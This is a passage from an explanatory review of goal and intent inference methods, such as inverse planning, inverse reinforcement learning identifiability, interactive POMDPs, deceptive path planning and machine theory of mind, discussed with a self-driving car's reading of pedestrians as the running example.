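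They tested GRAQL against Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method on two block-moving puzzles and a grid, with four similar goals per problem. They measured each method by its F-score, which combines the fraction of returned goals that are right with the fraction of right goals that are returned. A perfect score is 1. Given only 10% of the actions, GRAQL with the divergence measure scored between 0.80 and 0.90, and the planner-based method scored between 0.39 and 0.59. The planner-based method nearly always returned the right goal, but it often returned other goals tied with it.

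The results changed when the actor took some wrong steps and had to go back. Adding up values worked very well on the puzzles, with average scores of 0.95 and 0.98. On the grid, which is the closest of the three to a person walking, the planner-based method averaged 0.77 and beat every version of GRAQL.

Both methods assume that an actor heads for the goal efficiently, apart from random slips, but people have habits. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of somebody whose grocery shop is to the north-east and whose workplace is to the south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally short, and this person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If they walk east one morning, an observer who assumes only efficiency can't tell which place they are heading for, while one who knows this habit infers that they are going to work.

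GRAIL learns such habits by training a policy for each candidate goal to imitate recorded paths of agents who were pursuing that goal. The simplest variant, behavioural cloning, learns to predict the recorded action in each state. Two others train the policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings. When a new path comes in, GRAIL compares each policy's actions with the observed ones and picks the goal with the smallest average squared difference, without needing a planner.

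Elhadad and colleagues compared it with GRAQL on a 9 by 9 grid. These are some of the F-scores:

| Behaviour | Candidate goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | GRAIL (cloning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Shortest path | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Needless turning on the spot | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Needless turning on the spot | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Habitual route | 2 | 20–40% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.00 |

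Cloning had no advantage when the actor took the shortest path, although one of the other variants scored 0.92 with six goals. It helped most when the actor was inefficient in a regular way. The test on habitual routes favoured cloning, however, because the researchers wrote the habit into both the training and test paths, and GRAQL had no examples of it. The result shows how much examples of a habit help an observer that has them.

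A car would need recordings of people whose goals somebody knew, which it often won't have because street video seldom includes that information. It also rarely meets the same pedestrian twice, so it could learn the habits that people on a street share but not one person's preference for the park. Behavioural cloning needed only seven examples per goal and about five seconds of training, compared with about 300 seconds for GRAQL. But both programs work from a fixed list of goals in an unchanging environment. If the city puts up a railing, a planner needs only the new map, while learned policies may need new practice or new recordings.

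### Who is with whom?

If there are several pedestrians instead of one, the car also has to work out which of them belong together. Five people can be divided into groups in 52 ways, and ten people in 115,975 ways. Each group can have any goal on the list.

MAGR-BB, the program that Thomas and colleagues published in June 2026, infers teams and goals together. It uses a single network that takes a candidate team and a candidate goal as inputs, and estimates how likely each member's observed action would be if that team had that goal. It also takes into account what the member's supposed teammates did at the same moment. The score of a team $T$ with goal $g$ is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all members and time steps:

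$$S(T, g) = \sum_{t} \sum_{i \in T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t, T, g)$$

A very small minimum probability keeps one surprising action from ruling out a hypothesis. If a recording ends without the team reaching the goal, the program also subtracts a fixed penalty.

A complete hypothesis divides everybody into teams and assigns each team a goal. Its score is the sum of the team scores, $S(T_1, g_1) + S(T_2, g_2) + \ldots$, and this makes it possible to discard many hypotheses at once. For any division $P$ into teams, no choice of goals can beat

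$$U(P) = \sum_{k} \max_{g} S(T_k, g)$$

which gives each team its best-scoring goal. Say that two pedestrians have ten possible goals, and that the best explanation found so far, a shared goal, scores −4. If they are strangers, their best separate scores are −3 and −2.5, which add up to −5.5. The program can then skip all 100 combinations of separate goals without looking at them. Old bounds also stay valid, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and new observations can only lower a score.

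The benchmark has four agents in two teams of two. Each team builds a stack of two to four blocks from its own set of seven, which allows 1,092 goals per team. There are six ways to assign the agents to the teams, so there are $6 \times 1{,}092^2 = 7{,}154{,}784$ hypotheses at every step. MAGR-BB keeps the ten best. At the final step it built only those ten, and at every step its top hypothesis matched that of an exhaustive search.

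The running time fell much less, by a factor of 2.43 to 2.91, because assembling hypotheses takes little time once the team scores exist, and the program still had to do about half of the score updates, or 61% when the agents' actions were noisiest. The program always ended with the right teams and goals, though Thomas and colleagues ran only five trajectories at each of four noise levels. It identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average. The goals took at least 6.4 steps, in trajectories that averaged 7.0 to 8.4 steps, so the agents had almost finished by then, and a car would need to identify goals earlier.

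The program also assumes that the observer sees every agent and every action, so it can't account for someone hidden behind a van. It scores each team without regard to the other teams' goals, which is harmless in the benchmark because the teams work with separate blocks. But on a street, a woman may be standing still only because a cyclist wants to get past, and her behaviour makes sense only in light of the cyclist's goal.

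### When the other agent is inferring too

These methods all assume that the pedestrian walks as she would if nobody were watching. But she may be trying to predict what the car will do. She may even step up to the kerb so that the car will infer that she wants to cross. To interpret that step correctly, the car has to consider what she expects it to infer.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) sets out the best-known formal treatment, the interactive POMDP. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a single agent that revises the probabilities of possible states with every percept, as the car did when the oncoming driver braked, and uses them to choose its actions. In the interactive version, the agent assigns probabilities to combinations of a physical state and a model of what the other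 agent wants, can perceive and currently believes.

This makes each revision take more work. The car has to predict the pedestrian's action under every model of her, then estimate what she has just perceived and how that changed her beliefs, including any about the car.

To keep this reasoning from going on forever, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi define levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and so on. For example, a level-0 pedestrian treats the traffic as noise and waits for a gap. A level-1 car infers her goal by assuming that she reasons this way. A level-2 pedestrian anticipates the car's inference and steps forward to influence it.

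Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the benefit of modelling another agent with a game. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. A player can open a door or listen for growls, which come from the tiger's side 85% of the time. A second player faces the same doors, and whenever either player opens one, the tiger is placed at random again. A player who treats the other as noise has to trust every old growl a little less, because a door may have opened since. With a model of the other player, it can estimate when the other has heard enough to open a door, and revise that estimate if it hears a door creak. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that planning with such models is never worse than treating the other player as noise, and is usually better.

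The computation needed grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. If an agent considers $M$ models at each level, solving its problem at level $l$ requires solving on the order of $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models, this means about 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and even one POMDP can be very hard to solve. With unlimited nesting, no program can compute the exact answer, only approximations to it.

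Deeply nested beliefs are hard even to write down. At level 2, the car needs a probability for every belief that the pedestrian might have about the car's beliefs. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) proves that from this level on, no computable belief can cover all the possibilities, so programs have to restrict which ones they consider. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a method that needs less computation because it predicts the other agent as if the physical state were fully visible. Its recursion starts from an agent that assumes the other acts at random.

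Another way to save effort is to examine only the most likely hypotheses, as Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) do in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*. In their game, Alice wants to put two particular blocks out of ten next to each other, which gives 45 possible goals. Bob wants either to help or to hinder her but doesn't know which blocks she wants. An observer has to infer Bob's goal. If Bob carries a block away from Alice, he may be hindering her, or he may be trying to help but have guessed the wrong pair, so the observer must also infer which blocks Bob thinks she wants.

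Exact inference checks all 90 combinations of goals. Jha and colleagues trained a network to suggest likely goals for Alice, then used planning to check how well each suggestion explained the behaviour. With six suggestions, the observer was about as accurate as with all 90 combinations. The network's own accuracy at inferring Alice's goal was only about 17%, which was enough because its suggestions just had to be better than random ones. Another network, trained to name Bob's goal directly without planning, did poorly.

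This reduces the work at each level, but the observer still has to know how many levels there are. In this game it knew that Alice reasons at level 0 and Bob at level 1, and both chose their moves with the same kind of planner that it used to judge them. A self-driving car has no such information about a pedestrian. If it assumes she reasons at level 0, and she steps forward only to see whether it will brake, it will conclude that she has started to cross.

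## Theory: what behaviour alone cannot reveal

Inverse planning requires the car's designers to supply a list of candidate goals and an assumption about how sensibly people pursue them. Several proofs show that the car can't learn both just by watching pedestrians, however long it watches.

### Different goals, same behaviour

A reward function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, so it always belongs to the set of reward functions that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised, even though it explains nothing. Assuming noisy rationality rules it out, because an agent with this reward function would act at random.

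The same behaviour can fit more than one goal. A woman standing at the kerb in heavy traffic may be waiting for a gap or for a friend. Both goals predict that she will stand still, so watching her for another minute doesn't change the odds. Her behaviour begins to distinguish the two goals only when a gap comes.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open when the observer knows a noisily rational agent's whole policy and its environment. Two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by some combination of two changes. One is potential shaping, which turns a reward $R$ into

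$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent gets a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving, so its best choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise concludes that behaviour determines a reward function only up to such a potential. The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

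Neither change affects how the agent would rank any two policies in the same environment, so the ambiguity is harmless there, but it may matter in a new environment. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 point for each outcome, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so if the rewards for going left are the exact negatives, an agent with either reward function tries to go right. Once the grid dries and moves become reliable, the agent with the first reward function still goes right, but the agent with the second goes left.

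The remedy is to watch the same agent in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that two environments are enough to recover the reward function up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in each. A self-driving car might compare how people cross a street when the road is dry and when it is icy, provided that they want the same things in both conditions.

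### When rewards depend on what others do

Behaviour is also ambiguous when outcomes depend on other people's choices, because people with different preferences can act alike. Suppose a pedestrian must decide whether to step out before she knows whether the driver will yield. Waiting is worth 0 to her, crossing in front of a driver who yields is worth 10, and having to jump back is worth −5. If 20% of drivers yield, stepping out is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 on average, so she usually waits. A second pedestrian also values waiting at 0, but values the other two outcomes at 2 and −3. His average is also −2, so he waits just as often. If half of all drivers yielded, her average would rise to 2.5 and his only to −0.5, so she would usually step out and he would usually wait.

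*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) shows that without further assumptions an observer can recover only averages of this kind. It also describes a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If both always hunt the stag, the observer learns only that neither would do better by switching to hares while the other keeps hunting the stag. The rewards for all other combinations could be anything, so hunting hares together might be nearly as good as hunting the stag, or it might be worth −10.

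Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that in some games, an observer who sees only responses to one fixed policy can't be confident of choosing well, even after infinitely many observations. A car that never slows down has this problem with pedestrians. They propose that the observer vary its own behaviour. In the example above, a yielding rate of 20% gives one equation for the pedestrian's two unknown values, $0.2x + 0.8y = -2$. A rate of 50% gives another, $0.5x + 0.5y = 2.5$, and the only solution to both is her true values, 10 and −5. This assumes that the observer knows how noisy her choices are, since it has to infer the averages, −2 and 2.5, from how often she steps out.

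### Competent or perverse?

One ambiguity remains however varied the environments are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner turns her wants into actions, and it includes her skill, biases and mistakes. Together, the planner and reward function produce her policy, $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows this policy perfectly and has to split it into planner and reward, with no assumptions about how rational she is.

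The observer can't do this, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into her policy. Take a pedestrian who crosses when there is a gap and waits when there isn't. All of these descriptions fit everything she does:

| How she plans | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She usually chooses well | To reach the far pavement unhurt |
| She chooses as if she wanted the opposite of what she wants | Not to reach the far pavement unhurt |
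| She would act like this whatever she wanted | Nothing |
| She takes whichever action is most rewarding at once | To do exactly what she does at each moment |

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation in such cases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward. The program for the perverse pedestrian in the second row is barely longer than the one for the competent pedestrian, because it only adds two minus signs, which cancel out. The programs for the last two rows contain little more than a copy of her policy.

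A realistic description probably needs a longer program than either of those, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They point out, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and that the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of somebody's biases would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, between cultures and within them.

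If the car only has to predict where the pedestrian will go, it can use any row of the table, since all four predict the same movements. The choice of row matters once the car gives her goal some weight. If it used the second row, it would try to stop her from crossing.

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Designers can build the same assumptions into a car. Noisy rationality already includes the assumption that $\beta$ is positive. In a single choice, reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the values would leave every probability unchanged, so the data can't justify this assumption.

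Few would dispute that a pedestrian at the kerb doesn't want a car to hit them, but a man who runs through traffic to catch a bus is harder to interpret. He may value his time very highly or misjudge the danger, and human observers may disagree about which.

Asking a pedestrian what she wants would help if she answers honestly. A question or a hand signal can quickly settle whether she is waiting for a gap in traffic or for a friend. But answers and signals are behaviour too, so Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies to them. A pedestrian who always acted against her own goals would wave the car on when she wanted it to stop.

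### Confident errors

An assumption about rationality can also be wrong. Random slips tend to cancel out, but a systematic mistake biases the inference in the same direction every time. Suppose a pedestrian wants to cross but wrongly believes crossing here is illegal, so she walks along the kerb towards a distant crossing that isn't on the car's map. With the numbers from the earlier example, the car puts the probability that she wants to cross at 0.25% after three such steps, and watching her for longer makes it more certain that she doesn't.

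Skalse and Abate identify which errors still let the observer rank all policies correctly. If it assumes the wrong $\beta$ but gets everything else right and knows her whole policy, its ranking is correct and only the scale of the inferred reward is wrong. Assuming half the true $\beta$, for instance, makes everything seem to matter twice as much to her. This doesn't change which action the car infers she prefers, but it could change what the car does, because the car multiplies the size of her benefit by a social weight.

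Errors about the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose the pedestrian can cross directly or by way of a traffic island, and her discount factor is 0.9. If we add 90 to her reward for reaching the island and subtract 100 from her reward for going on to the far side, the changes cancel out, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and she behaves as before. But a car that assumes a discount factor of 0.8 calculates 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10, so it treats the island as more attractive under the new reward function. Scaling up both changes can make this discrepancy as large as we like.

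Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error about the discount factor, or about the effects of actions, can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case, and it involves reward functions that few people have, such as one that gives a pedestrian 90 points for reaching a traffic island and takes away 100 for leaving it. A designer who rules out such reward functions may get better results. Human behaviour also departs from the standard models in known ways, such as people often giving losses more weight than gains.

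According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, behaviour also doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together unless the observer makes assumptions that restrict them. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a hand that only one possible hand of Bob's can beat, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think that her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the winning hand. If the observer knows what she wants, it can learn something about her beliefs from her call. It could learn what she wants by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

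*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's beliefs about how the world works as partly unknown and examines which actions are possible given that uncertainty. A self-driving car, for example, might prepare both for the case where a pedestrian has seen it and for the case where they haven't.

### Starting from the wrong candidates

In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) tested how much an observer's inferences depend on the candidate rewards it starts with. Their method, MIRL-ToM, infers the rewards of teammates who may not know each other's goals. It starts from a list of reward profiles, which are guesses at what an agent in a given role might want. From each agent's actions, it works out which profiles the teammate would have found likely at each moment. It then looks for reward weights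 that would make each agent behave as it did in the recordings, given what it believed about its teammate.

The researchers tested MIRL-ToM on a simulated rescue, in which a medic and an explorer search a grid for victims and have to evacuate each one together. They set the true rewards and recorded 16 runs of 25 steps. When the reward search assumed throughout that each agent's teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the weights never settled. They did settle when the list of possible profiles contained the true one, the opposite one and one with no goals. The list needed only something close to the true profile, since the weights also settled when it included two partial versions instead, one with only the task-related goals and one with only the social ones.

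Even then, the method didn't recover the true weights. These are some of the medic's:

| What the medic gets rewards for | True weight | Teammate's goals known | True profile on the list | True profile missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

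According to these results, the medic cares about waiting roughly as much as about evacuating victims, but its true reward for waiting is only about a twentieth as large. Yet a medic with the learned weights behaved much like the original. Wu and colleagues added up the differences between the two in how often they took each action and how far they stayed from victims. The total was between 4.5 and 7.5, compared with 2.4 for a medic with the true rewards and different random choices, and 30.6 for one with the opposite rewards. MIRL-ToM therefore reproduced the medic's behaviour much better than it recovered the rewards behind it, as we would expect given the ambiguity of rewards. All the agents were programs that planned two steps ahead, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on people.

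### People who hide their goals

Someone can mislead an observer by exploiting the assumption that people take efficient routes. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), a paper on how robots can reveal or conceal their goals through movement, describes Masters and Sardina's distinction between dissimulation, which hides the true goal, and simulation, which suggests a false one.

Suppose an observer watches a man leave a station. His hotel is six blocks north and four blocks west, and a museum is six blocks north and four blocks east. The observer uses inverse planning with $\beta = 1$, assigns each block a penalty of 1 and considers both destinations equally likely.

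To hide his goal, he walks six blocks north and then four west. This is one of the shortest routes to the hotel, so the deception doesn't make his walk any longer. The first six blocks are equally good for both destinations, so the observer's probabilities stay at 50% for more than half the journey.

To suggest a false goal, he first walks two blocks east. The observer is now 98% sure that he is going to the museum, and remains so while he walks six blocks north. Then he turns west. After two blocks the odds are even again, and the hotel becomes the more likely destination only on the next block, the eleventh of fourteen. The trick adds four blocks to his walk.

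An observer can protect itself by adding deceivers to its list of hypotheses. If one walker in ten pretends in this way, the observer should never be more than 90% sure, before the turn, that a walker is heading for the museum. This also makes it less sure about the honest walkers. The deceiver may then change tactics. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated encounters in which the observer can learn. Most earlier research on deceptive routes assumed a passive observer, according to *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), which considers an observer that can interfere with the deceiver's surroundings.

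Most pedestrians have little reason to deceive a car about where they are going, because they are safer if it predicts their path correctly. They are more likely to mislead it by stepping forward only to test whether it will brake. Braking for such a step delays the car by a few seconds, but a car that learns to ignore these steps may hit someone who means to cross.

### How much the car needs to know

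A car can often act well without resolving these ambiguities, since it only needs to know the goals that affect its next move. Bergerault and colleagues therefore aim for a reward function that leads to good decisions, even if it isn't the true one. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) keeps all the reward functions that fit the behaviour when there isn't enough information to choose between them.

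The car can then check whether its decision would be the same for every member of the set. Suppose there is an 88% chance that the pedestrian wants to cross, and that giving way would save her between 6 and 15 seconds if she does. Her expected benefit is between 5.3 and 13.2 seconds. With a social weight of 1, the whole range exceeds the passenger's delay of 4 seconds, so the car should give way without finding out more. With a social weight of 0.5, the range is 2.6 to 6.6 seconds, so the right choice depends on how much time she would save.

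## Simulated games: learning to infer another agent's goal

Around 2018, several research groups tried to get agents to learn how others pursue their goals, instead of having a designer specify it. The agents learned by playing or watching many small computer games.

### Using one's own policy as a model

Raileanu and colleagues called their method Self Other-Modeling. An agent that has learned to pursue many goals already has a policy for each of them. When another player moves, the agent can search for the goal that would have led the agent itself to make the same move.

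The policy is a neural network $f$ with three inputs: the board as it looks from one player's position, that player's goal, and a guess at the opposite player's goal. It gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the reward to come. The agent uses the same network both to act and to interpret the other player:

$$\text{acting: } f(s_{\text{self}}, z_{\text{self}}, \tilde z_{\text{other}}) \qquad \text{interpreting: } f(s_{\text{other}}, \tilde z_{\text{other}}, z_{\text{self}})$$

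Here $s$ is the board as seen from a given position, $z$ is a goal and the tilde marks a guess. To interpret the other player, the agent takes as input the board as seen from that player's position and swaps the two goals.

At the start of a game, the guess gives every goal equal weight. After each move by the other player, the agent runs the network in interpreting mode to get the probability of that move, then adjusts the guess, usually ten times, to raise that probability. It then takes the goal with the most weight and enters it into the network in acting mode to choose its own move. The network itself changes only at the end of the game, in response to the reward. Nobody tells the agent the other player's goal, even during training.

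This amounts to inverse planning with the agent's own policy in place of a planner. But the agent acts only on the goal it considers most likely and ignores the probabilities. A car that worked this way would treat a 55% chance that a pedestrian wants to cross the same as a 98% chance.

Raileanu and colleagues tried the method in three games. In the coin game, two players share an 8 by 8 board with four coins in each of three colours. Each player has one colour as its goal, can't see the other's goal and gets ten moves. Both then receive the same reward, which is the sum of the squares of the number of coins they collected together in each player's colour, minus the square of the number in the third colour. Suppose they have three coins in each player's colour and none in the third, for a reward of 9 + 9 = 18. If each picks up one more in its partner's colour, the reward rises to 32. If each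 instead picks up one in the third colour, it falls to 14. A player that doesn't know its partner's colour can't tell which of the other two colours raises the reward and which lowers it.

The recipe game is competitive. Each player needs three items, such as two suns and a star, and there aren't enough for both to finish. In the door game, each player has a goal behind one of five doors, and a door stays open only while a player stands on its switch at the far side of the board. Both players get 3 points as soon as either reaches its goal. So one player has to give up its own goal, work out which door the other is heading for and stand on that door's switch.

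Raileanu and colleagues counted an inference as correct only if the agent guessed the right goal and kept that guess until the end of the game. By this standard, the agents correctly inferred 60 to 80% of goals. Random guessing would get 20% right in the door game and at most about half in the other two. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of the correct inferences came within the first five steps.

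They compared the method with an agent that had no model of the other player and two that learned to predict the other player's next move, one with its policy network and one with a separate network. Against these three, the Self Other-Modeling agent won 75 to 80% of recipe games and lost 15 to 20%. It lost clearly to an agent that knew its opponent's true recipe. Its advantage over the first three was smaller in the door game, where it also took longer to infer goals.

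In the coin game, the two agents that predicted their partner's moves were right about half the time, with five moves to choose from. Yet they collected as many coins in the useless third colour as in their partner's colour. They didn't use their predictions to work out which coins the partner wanted.

The comparison favours Self Other-Modeling in one respect. Its guess about the other agent's goal has the same format as its own goal, so its policy can use the guess directly, while the other agents had to learn from the reward alone what their predictions implied about coins. The networks were also very small by today's standards, with hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. A larger network might learn what the predictions imply without a shared format.

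### When the other player is different

The method depends on the other player being like the agent. The players in these games were very similar because they had all learned the same game with similar networks. Even so, an agent in the door game had to learn both roles, walking to a goal and standing on a switch, before it could interpret a partner in either. Raileanu and colleagues list the other player being just like the agent among the assumptions they want to relax.

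A self-driving car could use its own policy as a model of pedestrians only if it first learned to cross roads on foot in a simulator. It would then interpret every pedestrian's behavior as if they walked the way it had learned to. If a man with a bad knee let several gaps in the traffic pass because he needed a longer one, the car would wrongly infer that he didn't want to cross.

Swapping the goals also assumes that the other player has already inferred the agent's goal correctly, because in interpreting mode the agent enters its own true goal where the other player's guess at it belongs. These agents failed to infer the other's goal in 20 to 40% of games. A car that made this assumption would interpret a pedestrian's steps as if she knew the car was about to turn left.

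### Learning from many agents

An observer can avoid using itself as the model if it has watched enough other agents. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained such an observer, which they called ToMnet. It has three parts:

- The character net reads recordings of one agent in earlier games. It turns each recording into a list of numbers and adds the lists up.
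- The mental state net reads what that agent has done so far in the current game.
- The prediction net combines both results with the current state. It predicts the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking and the squares it is likely to visit.

ToMnet trains on one agent after another and learns from its prediction errors. Its weights come to encode how agents generally behave, which serves as a prior. The character net's output adjusts this prior for the particular agent, much as a posterior would. For very simple agents that moved at random, ToMnet's predictions came close to those of exact Bayesian inference.

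To test whether ToMnet could infer goals, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that planned perfectly in 11 by 11 mazes. Each maze held four objects, and most agents strongly preferred one of them. In one test, ToMnet was given only isolated moments from up to ten earlier mazes, each showing the agent's position and the direction of its step. Its predictions of the agent's behaviour in a new maze improved as it was given more of these moments. Even without any, it predicted that an agent shut in with a single object would take that object.

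In another test, a fifth of the agents were penalised heavily for each step and generally took whatever object was nearest. ToMnet could distinguish them from the other agents after one complete recording. If an agent had gone out of its way to reach the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange again from anywhere in a new maze. When an agent had taken a nearby green object instead, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something close, whatever the colour.

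ToMnet also predicted the behaviour of agents that had learned by trial and error. It was trained on 120 of them and tested on 120 others. Among the agents that could see but had no memory, it separated two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following the wall on its right and one that followed the wall on its left.

### Agents that are wrong about the world

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. The child watches one person leave an object somewhere and a second person move it while the first isn't looking. The child then has to say where the first person thinks the object is.

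Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this in the maze. An agent that could see two squares in each direction had to reach a star before going to its favourite object, which it passed on the way. In some runs, the objects swapped places when the agent reached the star. If the agent could see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back towards the object's old position. Otherwise, it turned back as if nothing had changed. ToMnet, which was shown the whole maze, including the swap, predicted both patterns. But it didn't learn a sharp limit to the agent's view, and it overestimated the effect of distant swaps.

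The results were much the same when ToMnet had never seen a swap during training, so it can't simply have memorised how agents respond to one. It may have learned that agents act on what they have seen, or only that distant changes don't affect an agent's next step. Both lead to the same predictions in this maze. When the agents differed in how far they could see, ToMnet inferred each one's range from its past behaviour, but a distance rule with an adjustable range would explain that too. Such a rule would fail for a pedestrian who is looking at her phone and hasn't noticed a car two metres away.

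ToMnet could also output an estimate of an agent's beliefs, but only after training on agents that reported their own. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that this would scale, because real people's beliefs aren't labelled. They also point out that ToMnet was always given a view of the entire maze and never had to act in it.

A successor, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, November 2026), treats beliefs and preferences separately. It uses simulated pedestrians who each walk to one of 24 places, for example to eat or attend a class. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five of the places are closed. The network estimates preferences from ten earlier walks. It estimates beliefs by comparing those walks with five recent ones, since somebody who stops going to a favourite café may think it has closed.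 It then predicts the destination using only these two estimates and the current path.

Halfway along the path, the network's top choice was right 36% of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing and 35% for a version of inverse planning. With the whole path, inverse planning was right 93% of the time and the network 56%. That comparison gave inverse planning an advantage, because its formula closely matched how the simulator generated routes.

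The network was less successful with beliefs. A program that always answered "open" would be right at least 79% of the time, because no agent believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed. The network was right 76% of the time. It found some of the false beliefs, which that program never would, but its F-score for them was only 0.33. Removing the belief component changed the accuracy of predicted destinations by less than one percentage point. Training also required the true beliefs and preferences, which the simulator supplied.

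### Inferring goals while pursuing one's own

A car has to drive while it makes its inferences. Qi and Zhu (2018), in *Intent-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the two tasks apart. One component uses Bayes' rule to estimate what each other agent is trying to do, by comparing its path so far with the path it would take to each goal. A second component learns how much those goals matter. The value of pursuing goal $k$ is

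$$u(k) = v_k + \sum_j \sum_l w_{jkl}\, P_j(l)$$

where $v_k$ is the value of the goal by itself, $P_j(l)$ is the probability that agent $j$ is pursuing goal $l$, and $w_{jkl}$ is the amount by which that would raise or lower the value of $k$. The agent learns $v$ and $w$ from reward.

The agents were three simulated drones that had to spot people entering certain buildings. Suppose watching building A is worth 5 and watching building B is worth 4, and a second drone at the same building reduces that value by 3. If a teammate is heading for A with probability 0.8 and for B with probability 0.2, the expected value of A is 5 − 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 and that of B is 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4, so the drone should go to B.

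In a town they hadn't trained in, the drones saw 77.3% of the people who entered the four buildings. Drones that chose targets at random saw 34.4%, and drones that followed any person they noticed saw 35.2%. Drones controlled by a recurrent neural network, which has a memory but no separate estimate of goals, saw 14.3%. In the training town, all three of the network's drones had gone to watch the same building.

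Three drones at three of four buildings would see about 75% of entries, so the result is roughly what we would expect if the drones spread out. In the training town, which had five buildings, they saw about 60%, which again matches three buildings out of five. The drones could spread out by estimating each other's goals, but a fixed assignment of drones to buildings would also work. Qi and Zhu didn't test their learning formula without the estimated goals, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from inference and how much from using a formula that is easier to train than a recurrent network.

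*Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2023) extends GRAQL, which learns a table of values for each candidate goal, to agents that pursue several goals at once. The observing agent keeps every goal that explains the other agent's actions nearly as well as the best one does, giving more weight to recent actions. It then simulates how the game might continue if the other agent pursued those goals, and chooses its next step accordingly.

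In the game, agents collect scarce materials and make things from them. An axe takes iron and a stick, for example, and a bridge takes iron and wood. In one game the other agent's possible goals were an axe, a bed, a bridge, cloth and rope. When that agent picked up iron, the program all but ruled out a bed, cloth and rope as its goal.

Dann and colleagues tested ten scenarios with four kinds of partner, playing 500 games with each of the 40 combinations. In some scenarios an agent scored only for its own products, while in others its partner's products also raised or lowered its score. In all 40 combinations, the agent that inferred its partner's goals scored higher than a similar planner that ignored the partner, by 0.79 points on average. A planner that knew the partner's true goals scored 0.20 points higher still, so inferring the goals gave about four-fifths of the benefit of knowing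 them.

In nine of the 40 combinations, the agent that had to infer its partner's goals did better than the one that knew them. Dann and colleagues attribute this to how each agent predicted the partner's moves. The agent that knew the goals assumed that the partner pursued them all jointly, while the inferring agent assumed that the partner pursued one at a time, which fitted some partners better. Similarly, knowing a pedestrian's goal for certain would be of limited use to a car that predicts poorly how she will pursue it.

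The agent was also tested with a list of possible goals that left out the partner's actual goal. In one scenario the partner wanted sticks, but the list contained only cloth and planks. With one type of partner, the agent scored 3.04, compared with 4.37 for the informed planner and 2.32 for the planner that ignored the partner. The wrong list still helped because planks and sticks both require wood, so the agent correctly expected competition for it.

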